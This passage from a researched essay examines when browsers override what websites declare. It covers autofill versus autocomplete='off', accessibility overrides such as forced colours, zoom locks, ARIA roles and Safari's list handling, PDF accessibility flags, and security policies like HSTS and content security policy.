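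Chrome nearly always uses the type a site declares for a field. In most of the exceptions, Chrome's guess is more precise than anything the site could have declared. HTML has no value for a flat number, for example, so a developer who wants one has to write `address-line2`. Chrome also makes an exception for telephone fields because, according to a comment in its code, the declared types are "not very reliable". Google can also set a field's type from its server, which overrides everything else.

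The pooled votes can also be wrong. For some newer kinds of field, Chrome's engineers give the patterns priority because the server may have learned the wrong answer, and they hope it will learn the right one from the patterns. Chrome also overrides the server when the server labels a field as a password but the password model on the user's device identifies it as a box for a one-time code, a mistake the engineers say the server often makes.

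Chrome follows its own guess about a field over `autocomplete="off"` because "off" means only that the site doesn't want autofill. It doesn't indicate whether the field holds a city, a coupon code or somebody else's phone number.

### A postcode mistaken for a username

In 2013 a web developer reported that Firefox had put an administrator's username in the postcode field of a site's registration form for new members. This happened after someone had saved the administrator's login for the same site. The report became Mozilla bug 917325, *Password manager shouldn't autofill into username fields with inappropriate @autocomplete values*.

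The password manager had not used the address patterns at all. It followed a much cruder rule:

1. Find a password field.
2. Treat the text field just before it as the username.
3. Fill in the login saved for this site.

This rule works well on a login page because people type their username and then their password. On the registration page, the last field before the new password was the postcode. After the site limited postcodes to eight characters, a tester found that the fault appeared only with usernames short enough to fit.

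The developer suggested that the password manager check the field's `autocomplete` value, and Mozilla's 2019 fix did so. Firefox now rejects a field as the username if the site has given it any valid value other than `username`, `email`, `tel`, `tel-national`, "on" or "off". A field with no value can still be accepted. The work had been waiting on another bug for years, and one Mozilla developer also urged caution because "we can't blindly trust @autocomplete".

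Suppose the registration form asks for a town, a postcode and a new password, in that order. The result depends on what the site declares for the postcode:

| Value on the postcode field | Where Firefox puts the saved username |
|---|---|
| None | Postcode |
| `off` | Postcode |
| An invented value | Postcode |
| `postal-code` | Town |

Correctly declaring what the postcode field is for keeps the username out of it, but Firefox then puts the username in the field above. A Mozilla tester noticed this with a form that asked for a first name, a last name and a password. Once the last-name field was declared correctly, Firefox put the username in the first-name field. The developers confirmed that they had intended Firefox to keep looking for a username field. To keep the username out of the form altogether, a site has to declare what every text field above the password is for.

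Firefox's treatment of "off" is defensible because banks put "off" on real username fields. If Firefox had taken it as proof that a field was not a username, banks could have disabled the password manager again. The more direct remedy is for sites to mark the password field as `new-password`, which indicates that the saved login doesn't belong there.

In the Chromium report *autofill for forms not deactivatable* (2014), a developer described a "city" field that Chrome took for a username because it came before a password field. The project closed the report without a fix. Its programmers later made the password manager skip any field that a site had marked as a credit card field (*Password Manager should skip fields with credit card autocomplete attribute*).

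### Who pays for a wrong guess

A browser can wrongly fill a field or wrongly leave one empty. When it leaves a field empty, the user has to type, which is a minor nuisance on a laptop, a bigger one on a phone, and worse for some disabled people. According to MDN's *autocomplete HTML attribute*, people with cognitive disabilities may rely on the browser to recall personal details, and people with motor impairments benefit from typing less.

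When a browser fills in a field wrongly, the mistake often affects someone other than the person using it. In a Chromium bug report opened in 2015, developers described autofill replacing a member's details with those of the administrator editing them, and putting support staff's email addresses in customers' records. One developer had built a page that asked for a password before deleting a database table, but Chrome filled in the password, so the check no longer made users stop and think.

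A browser's suggestions can cause problems even if nobody accepts them. Many sites show their own list of matches under a box as the user types. One professional network used such a list to connect people who worked for the same company, but Chrome's suggestions covered it. Users couldn't see that their employer was already listed, so they added it again. SecureVideo, a videoconferencing service, had the same problem with the box for choosing whom to call, and its support team began telling customers to use Firefox.

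Autofill could also leave a page's own scripts with outdated information, because the browser didn't reliably notify them when it changed a field. Igor Minar, who worked on Angular, Google's framework for building web applications, told Stade that developers could avoid the bug only by turning autofill off. Chrome was about to remove that option without having fixed the notifications.

Google thought the benefits were much larger. When Stade announced in 2014 that Chrome would ignore "off" for addresses and cards, he expected to break "a very small number of sites" and improve many more, including a large share of the top sites' checkout pages. A colleague later wrote in the Chromium bug report that people submitted 25% more forms with autofill enabled than without it. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who leave autofill on may shop online more, and the comparison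 doesn't show what would happen on the forms that were marked "off". Stade's estimate also gives a shop where a visitor buys one T-shirt the same weight as an office system where somebody enters other people's addresses all day. But the developers in the bug report came to complain, so we can't tell from their stories how common the errors were.

An independent study by Nicolas Huaman and colleagues, *They Would do Better if They Worked Together* (2021), looked for clashes between password managers and websites in 2,947 user reviews and 372 GitHub issues covering 30 password managers. The researchers found 39 kinds of problem, built a small test page for each and tried them all on 15 password managers, for a total of 585 tests. Some problems arose because password managers handled standards such as the `autocomplete` attribute poorly, and others because websites had confusing login forms.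 Because the study started from complaints, it could identify kinds of failure but not how often an ordinary user meets one.

Filling the wrong fields can also leak data. A page might show boxes for a name and an email address but hide others for a phone number and a home address. When the user accepts a suggestion, the browser may fill them all. *Fill in the Blanks*, by Xu Lin, Panagiotis Ilia and Jason Polakis (2020), presented new ways of hiding fields that got past browsers' defences. On the 100,000 most popular websites, it found hidden fields in at least 5.8% of the forms that Chrome would autofill. Some forms hide boxes only until a customer needs them, but the page still receives the user's data. The paper also showed that a page could work out stored details from the preview that Chromium-based browsers display before the user accepts a suggestion.

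These results, from 2020 and 2021, predate enhanced autofill and the classifier for password forms, so the percentages may well have changed. The underlying difficulty remains, because the browser reads the page's code and the user sees only what the page displays.

### Decoys, invented values and renamed fields

Developers who could no longer turn off the browser's guessing tried to make it guess wrong. In the 2014 discussion where Kasting had welcomed Chrome's change, another participant suggested placing invisible username and password boxes above the real ones, so that Chrome would fill the invisible ones instead. By early 2016 a developer was complaining that Chrome 48 had broken a version of this trick. The developer had found another trick but refused to describe it in case Google blocked that too.

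The developer from SecureVideo found that "off" worked on every other field if the form contained one field with a real autocomplete value. So he added a hidden field marked `address-level4`, the most local level of a postal address. Stade accepted that this was a workaround and hoped that "the ugliness of it" would make developers reconsider whether they needed to disable autofill. Several people thanked the developer for the code and copied it.

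Others put invalid values in the attribute. Chrome left a field alone if the value was `respectMyAuthoritah` or `false`, but `false` did not work in Firefox. Changing the field's type to "search" worked for some people, but phones then showed a different keyboard.

Some developers disguised the words that Chrome was matching. One renamed a "city" field "dragonTown", which Chrome still recognised, and then "dragonDen", which worked. The developer didn't say why the first name failed, but a pattern that matches "town" would explain it. Another put an invisible character in the middle of the label "Suburb", which worked at first, but the id and name turned out to need disguising too. Renaming a field also changes the numbers that Chrome uses to look up pooled votes, so the browser loses that evidence as well.

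These tricks gave the browser less information. The developer of the professional network announced that its forms would never again use standard names and ids, so its members would lose autofill for everything except logins. MDN warns that made-up `autocomplete` values have a similar effect, and that they fail an accessibility requirement that software be able to tell what a field is for. Some of the users Google wanted to help by ignoring "off" were therefore worse off than if it had obeyed.

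Google had some reason not to obey "off" everywhere. Many sites had used it carelessly, and a shop that wrongly blocks autofill at the checkout inconveniences every customer. But developers with good reasons for wanting an empty field still wanted one after Chrome ignored their request. They tried to get it by changing the names, labels and descriptive values that Chrome still relied on, which made those less reliable too.

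### Chrome asks for legitimate uses of "off"

Google's engineers knew that some sites had good reasons to mark forms "off". In 2013 Weinberger had wanted Chrome to ignore "off" where it marked data as sensitive, but obey it where a site provided its own suggestions. But Stade asked how Chrome could know why a particular form was marked "off", and Sharp met the same difficulty at Mozilla in al_9x's bug report.

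In December 2015, Chromium's *Respect the autocomplete=off attribute on desktop for non credit card related fields* restored the attribute's effect on computers, but not on phones or for payment card fields. Developers immediately asked why phones should be different. Some reported that the problem persisted in later versions, including an experimental build.

A member of the Chrome team closed the bug report in early 2016, writing that developers had come to add "off" by default without thinking about users. Valid uses, such as systems for managing customer records, were a minority, the team member wrote, and autofill was especially valuable on phones because typing on them was difficult. The team member described ignoring "off" as Chrome's approach, without mentioning the partial reversal, and invited developers to submit legitimate uses in a new report, number 587466, where the team hoped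 for a more focused discussion.

Until then, the team suggested using a descriptive value that Chrome didn't know, such as `new-user-street-address`, so that Chrome would leave the field alone. This made the developers' trick official advice, but only for Chrome. Firefox follows the HTML Standard and treats an unknown value as if the site had declared nothing, so it may fill the same field.

The request for examples did not make "off" reliable again. According to stein (2021), developers had by June 2021 spent two years complaining in another bug report, with screenshots and detailed explanations, while Google's engineers ignored them. Chromium's late-2025 code still suppressed suggestions for most invented values, as the team had promised in 2016. A developer who wants Chrome to leave an address field empty is therefore better off using an invented value than "off", the standard value for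 this purpose.

### More precise signals

A site that wants an empty password field can use `new-password`, which makandra recommends for forms where an administrator adds a user. If a bank misused it on a login form to keep password managers out, customers trying to log in might be offered a new password. The value `off` has no comparable side effect, so a site loses little by adding it everywhere. This gives browser makers a reason to trust the more precise `new-password`, although the side effect only weakly deters misuse. A developer in the Chromium report was already adding `new-password` to every password field he wanted Chrome to leave empty, whether or not the field was for a new password.

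Makers of standalone password managers have given sites their own opt-out attributes: `data-1p-ignore` for 1Password, `data-lpignore` for LastPass and `data-bwignore` for Bitwarden. These are more precise than `autocomplete="off"` because each applies to one product and has one meaning. But a site that wants all three products to ignore a field has to include all three attributes, and none of them affects the browser's built-in password manager.

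## How accessibility settings and assistive software override the page

A person with low vision can set Windows to show every web page in yellow text on a black background, and the browser then drops the designer's colours at the user's instruction. If the same person opens a page with a screen reader, which reads pages aloud, the browser may also treat a list as being there only for layout and leave it out of the description that the screen reader works from. The browser infers this from the page's code without anyone requesting it, much as Chrome infers which box holds a postcode.

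Both practices override what the site's author declared, and browser makers defend both as a help to disabled people. But users notice some failures more easily than others. Someone who dislikes yellow text on black can change the setting, while someone who never hears that a page contains a list doesn't know there is anything to change.

### How a user's styles came to outrank the site's

CSS has allowed for disagreement between sites and users since its first version. A page's colours and text sizes can come from the browser's defaults, from the site's author, or from a style sheet that the user has written. When their rules conflict, the browser ranks them by a procedure called the cascade. MDN's *Introduction to the CSS cascade* gives this order, from weakest to strongest:

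1. The browser's ordinary rules
2. The user's ordinary rules
3. The author's ordinary rules
4. Animations
5. The author's rules marked `!important`
6. The user's rules marked `!important`

If a site sets its paragraphs in 12-point type and a user's style sheet sets them in 24-point, the browser shows 12-point. If the user adds `!important` to their rule, the browser shows 24-point, even if the site adds `!important` too. Browsers can also mark their own rules as important. Suzanne, who works on the CSS standard, explains that `!important` lets browsers "define what is out of bounds" and lets users insist on what they need most.

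The first version of CSS, from December 1996, ranked a page author's `!important` rules above the user's. Authors therefore "always had final say over styles" (Jacobs and Brewer, 1999, *Accessibility Features of CSS*). A November 1997 W3C draft of the second version still favoured authors.

Accessibility specialists objected on W3C's mailing lists that December. Charles Oppermann, in a message that Chisholm quoted, proposed giving browsers a "user always wins" switch. Jason White wanted `!important` to count only in a user's style sheet. Lie (1997), a co-creator of CSS, agreed with White but reported resistance from programmers who had built the first version "according to the book" and would have to reverse their work. He was leaning towards a separate marker, `!accessibility`.

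Jon Gunderson, another participant, thought that extra markers would only complicate matters, because most disabled people would never write a style sheet and would use the controls in their browser or operating system instead. Lie answered that browsers should offer simple controls but feed the user's choices into the cascade. He gave the Accessibility dialog box in Internet Explorer 4 as an example of a control that could use the new marker.

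In the second version of CSS, published in May 1998, W3C reversed the order so that the user's important rules overrode the page's important rules. W3C's *Appendix B. Changes from CSS1* lists this among the few changes that gave existing style sheets a different meaning. W3C (1999) said in a talk that the purpose was to make sure that the requirements of users with accessibility needs "will be met". McCathieNevile (2001), who worked at W3C, counted the reversal among the important changes that W3C's accessibility reviewers had brought about.

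Under this compromise, a site's styles still override a user's ordinary style rules, but rules the user marks `!important` override the site's. Because the user has marked the rule, the browser doesn't have to infer how much the larger type matters. But Gunderson was right that this is a lot to expect of people. A rule such as `P { font-size: 24pt ! important }` is easy for a programmer to write but useless to somebody who has never heard of CSS.

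### Forced colours and what a site may exempt

Windows has a simpler control, long known as high contrast. The user picks a small set of colours for text, links, buttons, selected text and the background, and Windows applies them everywhere. The name is misleading, according to Microsoft's *Styling for Windows high contrast with new standards for forced colors* (2020), because people can also choose colours with unusually low contrast. Some people use the feature to see text better, others to ease migraines or reduce visual clutter. On the web it is called forced colours.

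When forced colours mode is on, the browser colours each part of a page from the user's palette, using the link colour for links and the button colour for buttons. It does this outside the cascade. MDN's *forced-colors CSS media feature* explains that the browser treats the affected properties as though the author had never set them, so an author's `!important` has no effect. The browser also draws an opaque strip, called a backplate, behind any text that is on top of a picture. Microsoft developed these strips together with people who have low vision.

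The user has chosen forced colours, but the browser applies them without knowing what each colour on the page is for. Microsoft gives the example of a clothing service that shows customers three palettes, with labels such as "soft pastels", and asks which they prefer. Forced colours make the labels readable but remove the colour samples. Designers also use a soft glow to show which box the user is typing in, but the browser treats it as decoration and removes it. Internet Explorer removed background images, which caused problems on sites that used them for content. Its successor kept all background images. As a rule of thumb, the standard now has the browser keep backgrounds that the site loads from a file and remove those drawn with code, such as gradients.

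Developers can exempt parts of a page from forced colours with `forced-color-adjust: none`. In *CSS Color Adjustment Module Level 1*, a W3C Candidate Recommendation published in May 2026, Etemad and Atkins (2026) tell developers to use it only when they are adjusting the colours to the user's needs themselves, but browsers don't check whether they are. The setting passes down to everything inside an element, so a developer who puts it on the outermost element exempts the entire page.

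This exemption leaves the site with a surprising amount of power when a user has explicitly asked for something else. It exists because, as with autofill, the developer knows things the browser doesn't, such as that a coloured square is a sample of pastel pink. Developers who only want to adjust the result can instead choose among the user's own colours, for example by giving a heading the user's link colour. Edge has accepted this without an exemption since version 87. In Internet Explorer, a site could detect high contrast and put back any colour.

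Etemad and Atkins also cover users who want every page dark. A page's author can write `color-scheme: only light` to forbid the browser from darkening the page. If the author writes `light` without `only`, the browser has to recolour the page for a user who insists on dark, while keeping it legible. A user with an ordinary preference for dark still gets the light page. Most browsers offer only the ordinary preference, so `only` currently has little effect.

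Browsers often leave out backgrounds when printing to save ink. A page's author can ask for exact colours, for example to keep the alternating grey and white rows in printed driving directions, but under the standard, any preference the user has set overrides that request.

| What the user insists on | Can the site still refuse? |
|---|---|
| A style rule marked `!important` | No |
| Forced colours | Yes, with `forced-color-adjust: none` |
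| A dark page | Yes, with `color-scheme: only light` |
| Saving ink when printing | No |

Even standards that W3C wrote with disabled people in mind don't always let a user's explicit request override the site. The site can refuse a change when software would have to recolour a page it can't interpret, but not when the user has specified the result, such as 24-point type.

These settings also reduce privacy, because a page's scripts can read the colours that the browser has applied and use them to help recognise the user from one site to another. Etemad and Atkins considered hiding the colours from scripts but judged the drawbacks too great.

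According to Microsoft (2025), Firefox and all browsers based on Chromium supported the forced colours standard by June 2025. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), part of a yearly survey of millions of websites, found rules for forced colours on only 19% of mobile pages. On the other pages, users depend on the browser's defaults.

### The zoom lock

Mobile sites can include a line of code that sets how the page fits the screen. Adding `user-scalable=no` to that line asks the browser not to let readers enlarge the page by pinching. Developers have used this to protect a layout or to stop the page from jumping when someone taps twice, but it can make the site unusable for a reader who needs larger text.

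On iPhones, the override of zoom restrictions began as a user setting. 456 Berea Street's *The iOS Zoom setting disables maximum-scale=1 and user-scalable=no* reported in 2011 that turning on Zoom, one of the phone's accessibility features, also let users zoom in on web pages that had disabled zooming. The writer thought this was a reasonable compromise between users and designers, but worried that people wouldn't know the setting existed.

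In September 2016 Apple stopped relying on the setting. WebKit's *New Interaction Behaviors in iOS 10*, from the team behind Safari's engine, announced that Safari would ignore `user-scalable=no` and the related limits on scale for everyone. The team explained that sites had been making text too small to read and preventing users from enlarging it, and that phones now varied so much in size and resolution that a designer could hardly pick one text size to suit them all. The team expected some sites to break until their owners updated them.

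Apple made an exception for apps that show web content inside their own screens, where the page can still block zooming unless the app's developer decides otherwise. karlcow soon reported to Mozilla, in *user-scalable, min-scale and max-scale will be ignored starting with iOS10*, that a test page that tried to block zooming succeeded in Firefox but not in Safari on the same iPhone, because Firefox used Apple's component for showing web content in apps.

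Other browser makers mostly kept the lock and offered a way out of it. In December 2020 Peter-Paul Koch, a web developer who tests browsers, published the results in QuirksMode's *user-scalable=no and suppressing zoom suppression* (2020):

| Browser | Does the lock work by default? | Can the user release it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safari and Chrome on iPhones | No | Not needed |
| Samsung Internet | No | Not needed |
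| Chrome, Edge and Firefox on Android | Yes | Yes, in the settings |
| UC on Android | Yes | A setting exists but does nothing |

Koch had believed that every browser stopped letting pages disable zoom years earlier. He argued that a setting would not solve the problem, because ordinary users don't look for one and "don't even know that they're missing something". Frontend Focus' *Please, stop disabling zoom* found the setting under Accessibility in both Firefox and Chrome, where it is called "Force enable zoom". To recognise it by that name, a user must already have worked out why pinching does nothing.

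Mozilla's developers knew that they could follow Apple in overriding the zoom lock by changing one default value. One of them called the lock an accessibility problem and thought the change looked safe now that Safari had made it. They closed karlcow's report some years later without making the change, because they hadn't heard of any broken sites. That was a sensible way to check whether Firefox displayed sites correctly, but a poor way to check whether people could read them, since a reader who can't zoom is likely to blame the site.

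Fewer sites now try to restrict zooming. HTTP Archive found in 2025 that 19% of mobile sites and 21% of desktop sites did so, one or two percentage points fewer than in 2024. Frontend Focus had quoted earlier figures of 29% and 24%. Only the mobile figure matters much, because desktop browsers ignore the restriction. Many mobile sites still include it even though Safari has ignored it since 2016.

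Developers complained about Apple's decision. Pea (2018) wrote in a bug report, "I'm a developer. Let me decide how I want my app to be used", and added that the change made pages zoom suddenly when people double-tapped a button. Another developer reported on WebKit's bug tracker that an application that managed its own scaling no longer worked on iPhones, although it still worked on every other phone. HTTP Archive has itself described disabling zoom as acceptable in a game with touch controls, where a player's fingers may zoom the page by accident.

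W3C's text said that authors should not lock zooming, which left them free to do so for a good reason. One developer also accused Apple of turning this into "MUST NOT/CANNOT". That description is fair, but the requirement applied only to authors, as W3C's own working group pointed out, and did not oblige browsers to enforce the lock, so Apple broke no rule by ignoring it.

Safari overrides the site by the earlier test, because the user has changed no setting. But Apple didn't have to guess what users wanted. A page that locks zoom looks the same in Safari as in Chrome until somebody pinches it, and a pinch is a very clear request to zoom. A double tap is less clear, which is why Pea's complaint is stronger than the general one about developers' freedom, though the user can undo an unwanted zoom in a second.

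Safari also guesses whether to follow the width declared in the same part of the page's code. Many sites declare that their layout fits the width of the device but then lay out content more than 1,000 pixels wide. If a phone followed the declaration exactly, it would show only the top left corner of the page. Safari's engine, WebKit, checks for this mismatch and shrinks the page to fit. A wrong guess would be obvious because the user can see the page.

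### Declarations that would strand a screen reader user

People who use screen readers often can't see the page, so they are less likely to catch a wrong guess. A browser describes each page to the screen reader in an accessibility tree, with items such as "link, Kitchen" or "list, three items". The browser derives most of the tree from ordinary HTML, and developers can correct it with a set of extra attributes called ARIA. *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2* (Diggs, Nurthen and colleagues, 2023) is the latest W3C standard for these attributes.

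One such correction is `role="presentation"`, which declares that an element is there only for appearance. The browser then leaves the element out of the accessibility tree but keeps its text. This is useful for a decorative frame, but if it were done to a link, someone navigating with the Tab key would land on an item that the screen reader couldn't identify.

Browsers therefore ignore the role on anything that can receive keyboard focus, including links and form fields. According to MDN's *ARIA*, they also ignore it on any element with one of ARIA's general-purpose attributes, such as `aria-describedby`, which points to a description. A developer who describes an element evidently did not mean to remove it.

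The standard itself requires this override, unlike the one for `autocomplete="off"`. It is also a much safer inference than most, because the author's own markup is contradictory. The author has made an element that people can operate but has declared that it has no meaning. A W3C test rule for decorative content describes such a conflict as showing "at the very least mismatching intentions". The browser can follow only one of those intentions, and it exposes the element because an unwanted link in the accessibility tree does less harm than a missing one.

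Browsers apply even this rule slightly differently, according to the W3C test rule, so an element may exist for users of one browser and not another. In *Presentational Roles Conflict Resolution*, a GitHub question about the standard's wording, a contributor asked about an image that can receive focus but has an empty text description, which is how page authors usually mark a picture as decorative. The rule covers roles that an author writes out or that an element inherits, and it wasn't clear whether an empty description counted as either. Several major browsers also ignore a related ARIA requirement to treat everything inside certain elements as presentational, according to W3C's *Element with presentational children has no focusable content*.

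A stronger attribute, `aria-hidden="true"`, removes an element and everything inside it from the accessibility tree but leaves it on the screen. Developers typically use it when a dialog box opens, to keep screen reader users from moving into the page behind it. If the script hides the page before moving keyboard focus into the dialog, the user is left on a button that the screen reader can no longer detect.

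ARIA 1.2 requires browsers to keep the focused element in the accessibility tree even if the author has hidden it. Since late 2024, Chrome has also refused to apply `aria-hidden` to any part of the page that contains the focused element. It writes a message telling the developer that it blocked the attribute, which is more explanation than most developers got when it ignored `autocomplete="off"`. The message suggests using `inert` instead, which makes content unreachable as well as hidden.

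Keyboard focus is good evidence that someone is using that part of the page, but its absence proves little, because a screen reader user can read paragraphs with a separate reading position that the browser may not detect. A script can therefore hide the text they are listening to. Browsers correct only the clearest misuses of `aria-hidden` and otherwise obey it, even when a developer has hidden something useful by accident.

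### Tables and lists that look like layout

In the 1990s web designers used tables to arrange pages in columns. A screen reader that interpreted the markup literally would announce rows and columns where a sighted person saw only a menu beside an article. Jacobs and Brewer warned in 1999 that such misuse could make pages "unintelligible" when read aloud.

Browsers responded by guessing which tables held data. Firefox, for example, treats a caption, header cells, visible borders or five or more columns as signs of a data table, and counts a table with a single row or column as layout. These rules are reasonable, but a browser can easily mistake a small borderless table of opening hours, with no header cells, for layout. A blind user may then hear a string of days and times without having the table commands that would connect them.

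Lists had a similar problem. Developers use the HTML element for lists to group menus, photographs, rows of buttons and other things, and then remove the bullets with the CSS rule `list-style: none`. Apple began work on a fix in 2013, and its engineer Chris Fleizach submitted patches in February 2014. The patches let Safari treat a list without bullets as layout, so that VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, would read the items without announcing a list.

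When a developer later reported this as a bug, WebKit replied that it was "a purposeful change due to rampant 'list'-itis by web developers". VoiceOver users had kept complaining that there were too many lists. The reply compared the change to how WebKit already distinguished layout tables from data tables.

The following fragment, adapted from that report, has both a list without bullets and a link with a presentation role:

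```html
<ul style="list-style: none">
  <li><a href="kitchen.html" role="presentation">Kitchen</a></li>
  <li><a href="dining.html">Fine Dining</a></li>
  <li><a href="storage.html">Storage</a></li>
</ul>
```

On an iPhone, Safari and VoiceOver would handle it roughly like this:

| Part of the page | What the author declared | What the accessibility tree contains | What VoiceOver says |
|---|---|---|---|
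| The `ul` element | A list of three items, shown without bullets | No list | Nothing |
| The first link | A link, and also that it has no meaning | A link named "Kitchen" | "Kitchen, link" |
| The other links | Two links | Two links | "Fine Dining, link", "Storage, link" |

The browser overrides the page's author twice. It ignores the presentation role, so the user keeps a link they would otherwise have lost. It also ignores the list, which spares the user an announcement but hides the fact that there are three links and that they belong together. Graham's *Removing list styles removes list semantics in iOS* describes how VoiceOver announces the list and how many items it has when the bullets are present.

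A developer who wants the list announced in Safari can add `role="list"` to the `ul` element. As with forced colours, the developer can override the change, but has to know about it first. HTML already defines a `ul` element as a list, so the official W3C checker warns that the extra role is unnecessary. One developer quoted by Weil worked for an agency that demanded code without warnings, and so couldn't meet that demand and also have lists announced in Safari.

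### Whether the list guess helped

Developers objected for years. In *Lists and Safari*, O'Hara (2019) pointed out that any styling that removes the bullets or numbers has the same effect, and contrasted this with rules such as `display: none`, which hide content from both sighted users and screen readers in every browser. Weil called Safari's behaviour an "intentional bug" and questioned whether browsers should protect users from developers' misuse of HTML at all. He thought having too many lists was a much smaller problem than missing image descriptions. Smith (2021) filed another complaint, which WebKit closed as "WONTFIX".

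In January 2019, Fleizach defended the change, writing that "things would be easy" if authors used HTML and ARIA correctly, but that in the real world Apple had to do something to make lists meaningful. Google's engineers had made a similar argument about `autocomplete="off"`.

*Much Ado About No Lists* (Eggert, 2019), an accessibility specialist's defence of Apple, argued that the relevant code had probably not harmed anyone, because it dated from 2014 and had hardly changed since mid-2015, yet the issue had "just" come up in 2019. Eggert also quoted Apple's James Craig, a former editor of the ARIA standard, who said that customers seemed much happier in the three years since the change. Eggert concluded that without signs of harm there was nothing to fix.

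The lack of complaints after the change is weaker evidence than Eggert thought. O'Hara's article traces the public discussion to a post by Gerard Cohen in September 2017, so developers had noticed well before 2019. More importantly, the people best placed to complain couldn't easily tell that anything was missing. A blind user knows what is annoying them when they hear "list" forty times on one page, but if they hear three links in a row, they have no way of knowing that the page's author declared a list. The complaints Apple received before the change are therefore decent evidence that VoiceOver said too much, but the lack of complaints since then is poor evidence that it now says the right amount.

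There are some signs that Apple went too far in not announcing lists without bullets. In December 2025, *VoiceOver on iOS fails to expose list semantics* (Kim, 2025) reported that iPhones still did not announce lists that Macs did. Kim had welcomed a recent improvement that made VoiceOver read out each item's position, as in "item 2 of 5", because it helped people with visual impairments navigate. They don't get that help on a list without bullets. Weil's correspondents had found in 2022 that Safari on the Mac announced such lists, so the same person could hear a list on a laptop and not on a phone. None of these reports measures how often people lose their place as a result, and nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether leaving out these announcements helps or harms screen reader users.

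Apple has shown some doubt about the details. In December 2020 Craig considered announcing all lists inside a page's navigation menu, calling it a reasonable change that would "appease many web developers", and MDN now describes those lists as exempt from the guess. Roselli (2023) reported that Safari was dropping lists with several items, contrary to a comment in its code. An Apple representative replied that the comment was probably out of date and added, correctly, that no standard specifies how screen readers should handle lists, so developers have none to hold Apple to.

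Mozilla considered matching Safari's behaviour in Firefox on the Mac. MarcoZ opened a report proposing the change because VoiceOver users would expect both browsers to behave the same way. O'Hara's article made one participant wonder whether this was a good idea, and pointed to a general shift towards trusting HTML over styling.

Developers adapted, as they had with autofill. Bell's *Removing list styles without affecting semantics* describes a team policy of adding `role="list"` to every list that has a class, which covers nearly every list a designer has styled. In November 2025 a developer complained on WebKit Bugzilla (2025) that fixing a small layout fault would mean adding the role to every list on a site. If enough teams add it by habit, VoiceOver will again announce menus and rows of buttons as lists, which its users had complained about, and Safari will no longer be able to distinguish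 them from real lists.

Browsers have caused worse trouble with tables. Some have stopped treating a data table as a table when a designer restyled it to fit a phone. Eggert, who saw no harm in the guess about lists, called this an entirely different issue. A list that isn't announced as one still makes sense when read in order, but a table of prices may not make sense without its rows and columns.

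### PDF files and text that publishers locked

The publisher of a PDF file can encrypt it and set flags that forbid printing, editing or copying. If the file opens without a password, these flags are effectively requests. A program that displays the text has already decrypted it, so the restrictions hold only as long as the program's maker respects them.

Screen readers need to extract the text of a PDF. In early versions of the format, one flag governed all text extraction, so a publisher who blocked copying also shut out blind readers, perhaps without realising. PDF 1.4, from 2001, added a separate flag for accessibility. Publishers could then forbid copying and still allow screen readers, though they could also continue to forbid both.

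Adobe let makers of assistive software register as a "Trusted Agent", and Acrobat then gave their products the text even where the publisher had withheld it. A blind person's access to a book could therefore depend on whether the maker of their screen reader had registered with Adobe.

PDF 2.0, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2017, deprecated the flag that publishers could use to block assistive software. Programs that read PDF files must now ignore the flag. Programs that write them must always set it to "allowed", because older reading programs may still obey it. Publishers can still ask these programs to block copying.

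This doesn't require users to change a setting or software to guess what a document's author meant. The format's maintainers decided that publishers should not have this choice, but they lifted the restriction for one purpose only. The IETF's drafts on AI preferences likewise list accessibility as a possible reason not to follow a site's request.

However, it is hard to limit an exemption to one purpose. Once a PDF reader passes text to assistive software, it has no way to check whether that software reads the text aloud or saves a copy. Adobe's register at least identified the software requesting the text. PDF 2.0 has no such check, which gives every screen reader access but also allows some copying.

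## Where browsers obey the site, and where overriding is disputed

PDF readers block copying when a publisher asks them to, although their makers could just as easily allow it. Browsers also obey certain declarations from websites, most of them about security, and enforce one even when the user tries to bypass it. Overriding other requests has led to lawsuits or to disputes among the people who write the standards.

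### Security policies

A site can send browsers a *content security policy*, which lists the places from which its pages may load scripts and other material. Suppose a shop's policy allows scripts only from the shop's own server. If an attacker inserts a script from elsewhere into a product review, the browser refuses to run it. This defends against cross-site scripting, the attack that made Mozilla's developers worried about filling in passwords automatically.

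A site can also forbid other sites from displaying its pages in a frame. Without that ban, an attacker could place a bank's page invisibly over a "play" button, so that a visitor who tries to click the button confirms a payment instead.

A browser could ignore either policy, because it has already received the page. Browser makers obey because the policies restrain outsiders and take almost nothing away from the user. Under the W3C specification for content security policies, a site's policy should also not interfere with the user's browser extensions or with scripts the user has saved as bookmarks.

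HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) restricts the user as well. Hodges (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, sets out the procedure, which works like this for a bank:

1. The bank's server sends the line `Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000` over an encrypted connection.
2. For the next 31,536,000 seconds, which is a year, the browser changes "http" to "https" in the bank's address before it connects.
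3. If anything is wrong with the encrypted connection, such as a certificate that the browser can't verify, the browser must end the connection.

On most sites, a user can click through a warning about a bad certificate. Hodges advises browser makers to leave out that option under HSTS, so the user can only wait and try again. The second and third steps are strict requirements for the browser, while leaving out the option is only advice. But a browser that offered the option would help users undo what the standard requires the browser to do.

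The rule is this strict because someone who controls the Wi-Fi in a café can pose as the bank, and a certificate warning may be the only sign. A customer in a hurry will be tempted to click through it. Hodges calls allowing users to do so "a recipe for a man-in-the-middle attack". The customer can't tell an attack from a harmless certificate error, but the bank knows that its certificate ought to work. With shared computers, by contrast, only the user could know whether the machine was public.

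Banks also claimed to be protecting customers when they used `autocomplete="off"`, and browser makers eventually stopped believing them. HSTS is easier to trust because a site that uses it carelessly mostly hurts itself, whereas a bank lost nothing by putting "off" on every field. For example, if a company applies HSTS to all its subdomains and one of them doesn't support encryption, customers can't reach that subdomain.

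HSTS also has drawbacks for users. Hodges acknowledges that sites could abuse the stored policies to track people. He also suggests letting users delete a policy, but wants this to be a deliberate act that people don't get used to performing just to get their work done. Users would then be able to override HSTS, but would be unlikely to do so by accident during an attack.

### Copy protection for video

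Browsers also enforce the publisher's restrictions when they play protected films. Under Encrypted Media Extensions, the site sends encrypted video, and a closed component in the browser, called a content decryption module, obtains a key from a licence server. The module decrypts the film and may prevent the user from recording it. A PDF reader can ignore a ban on copying, but a browser can't show the film without a suitable module. The encryption is an access control, although it depends on a component that browser makers agreed to put on the user's computer.

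In return, people can watch films without installing a separate plug-in. W3C's view is that enforcing such a bargain isn't disloyal, which is more convincing if users know what they have agreed to. Someone who presses "play" probably hasn't thought about whether they can save a clip.

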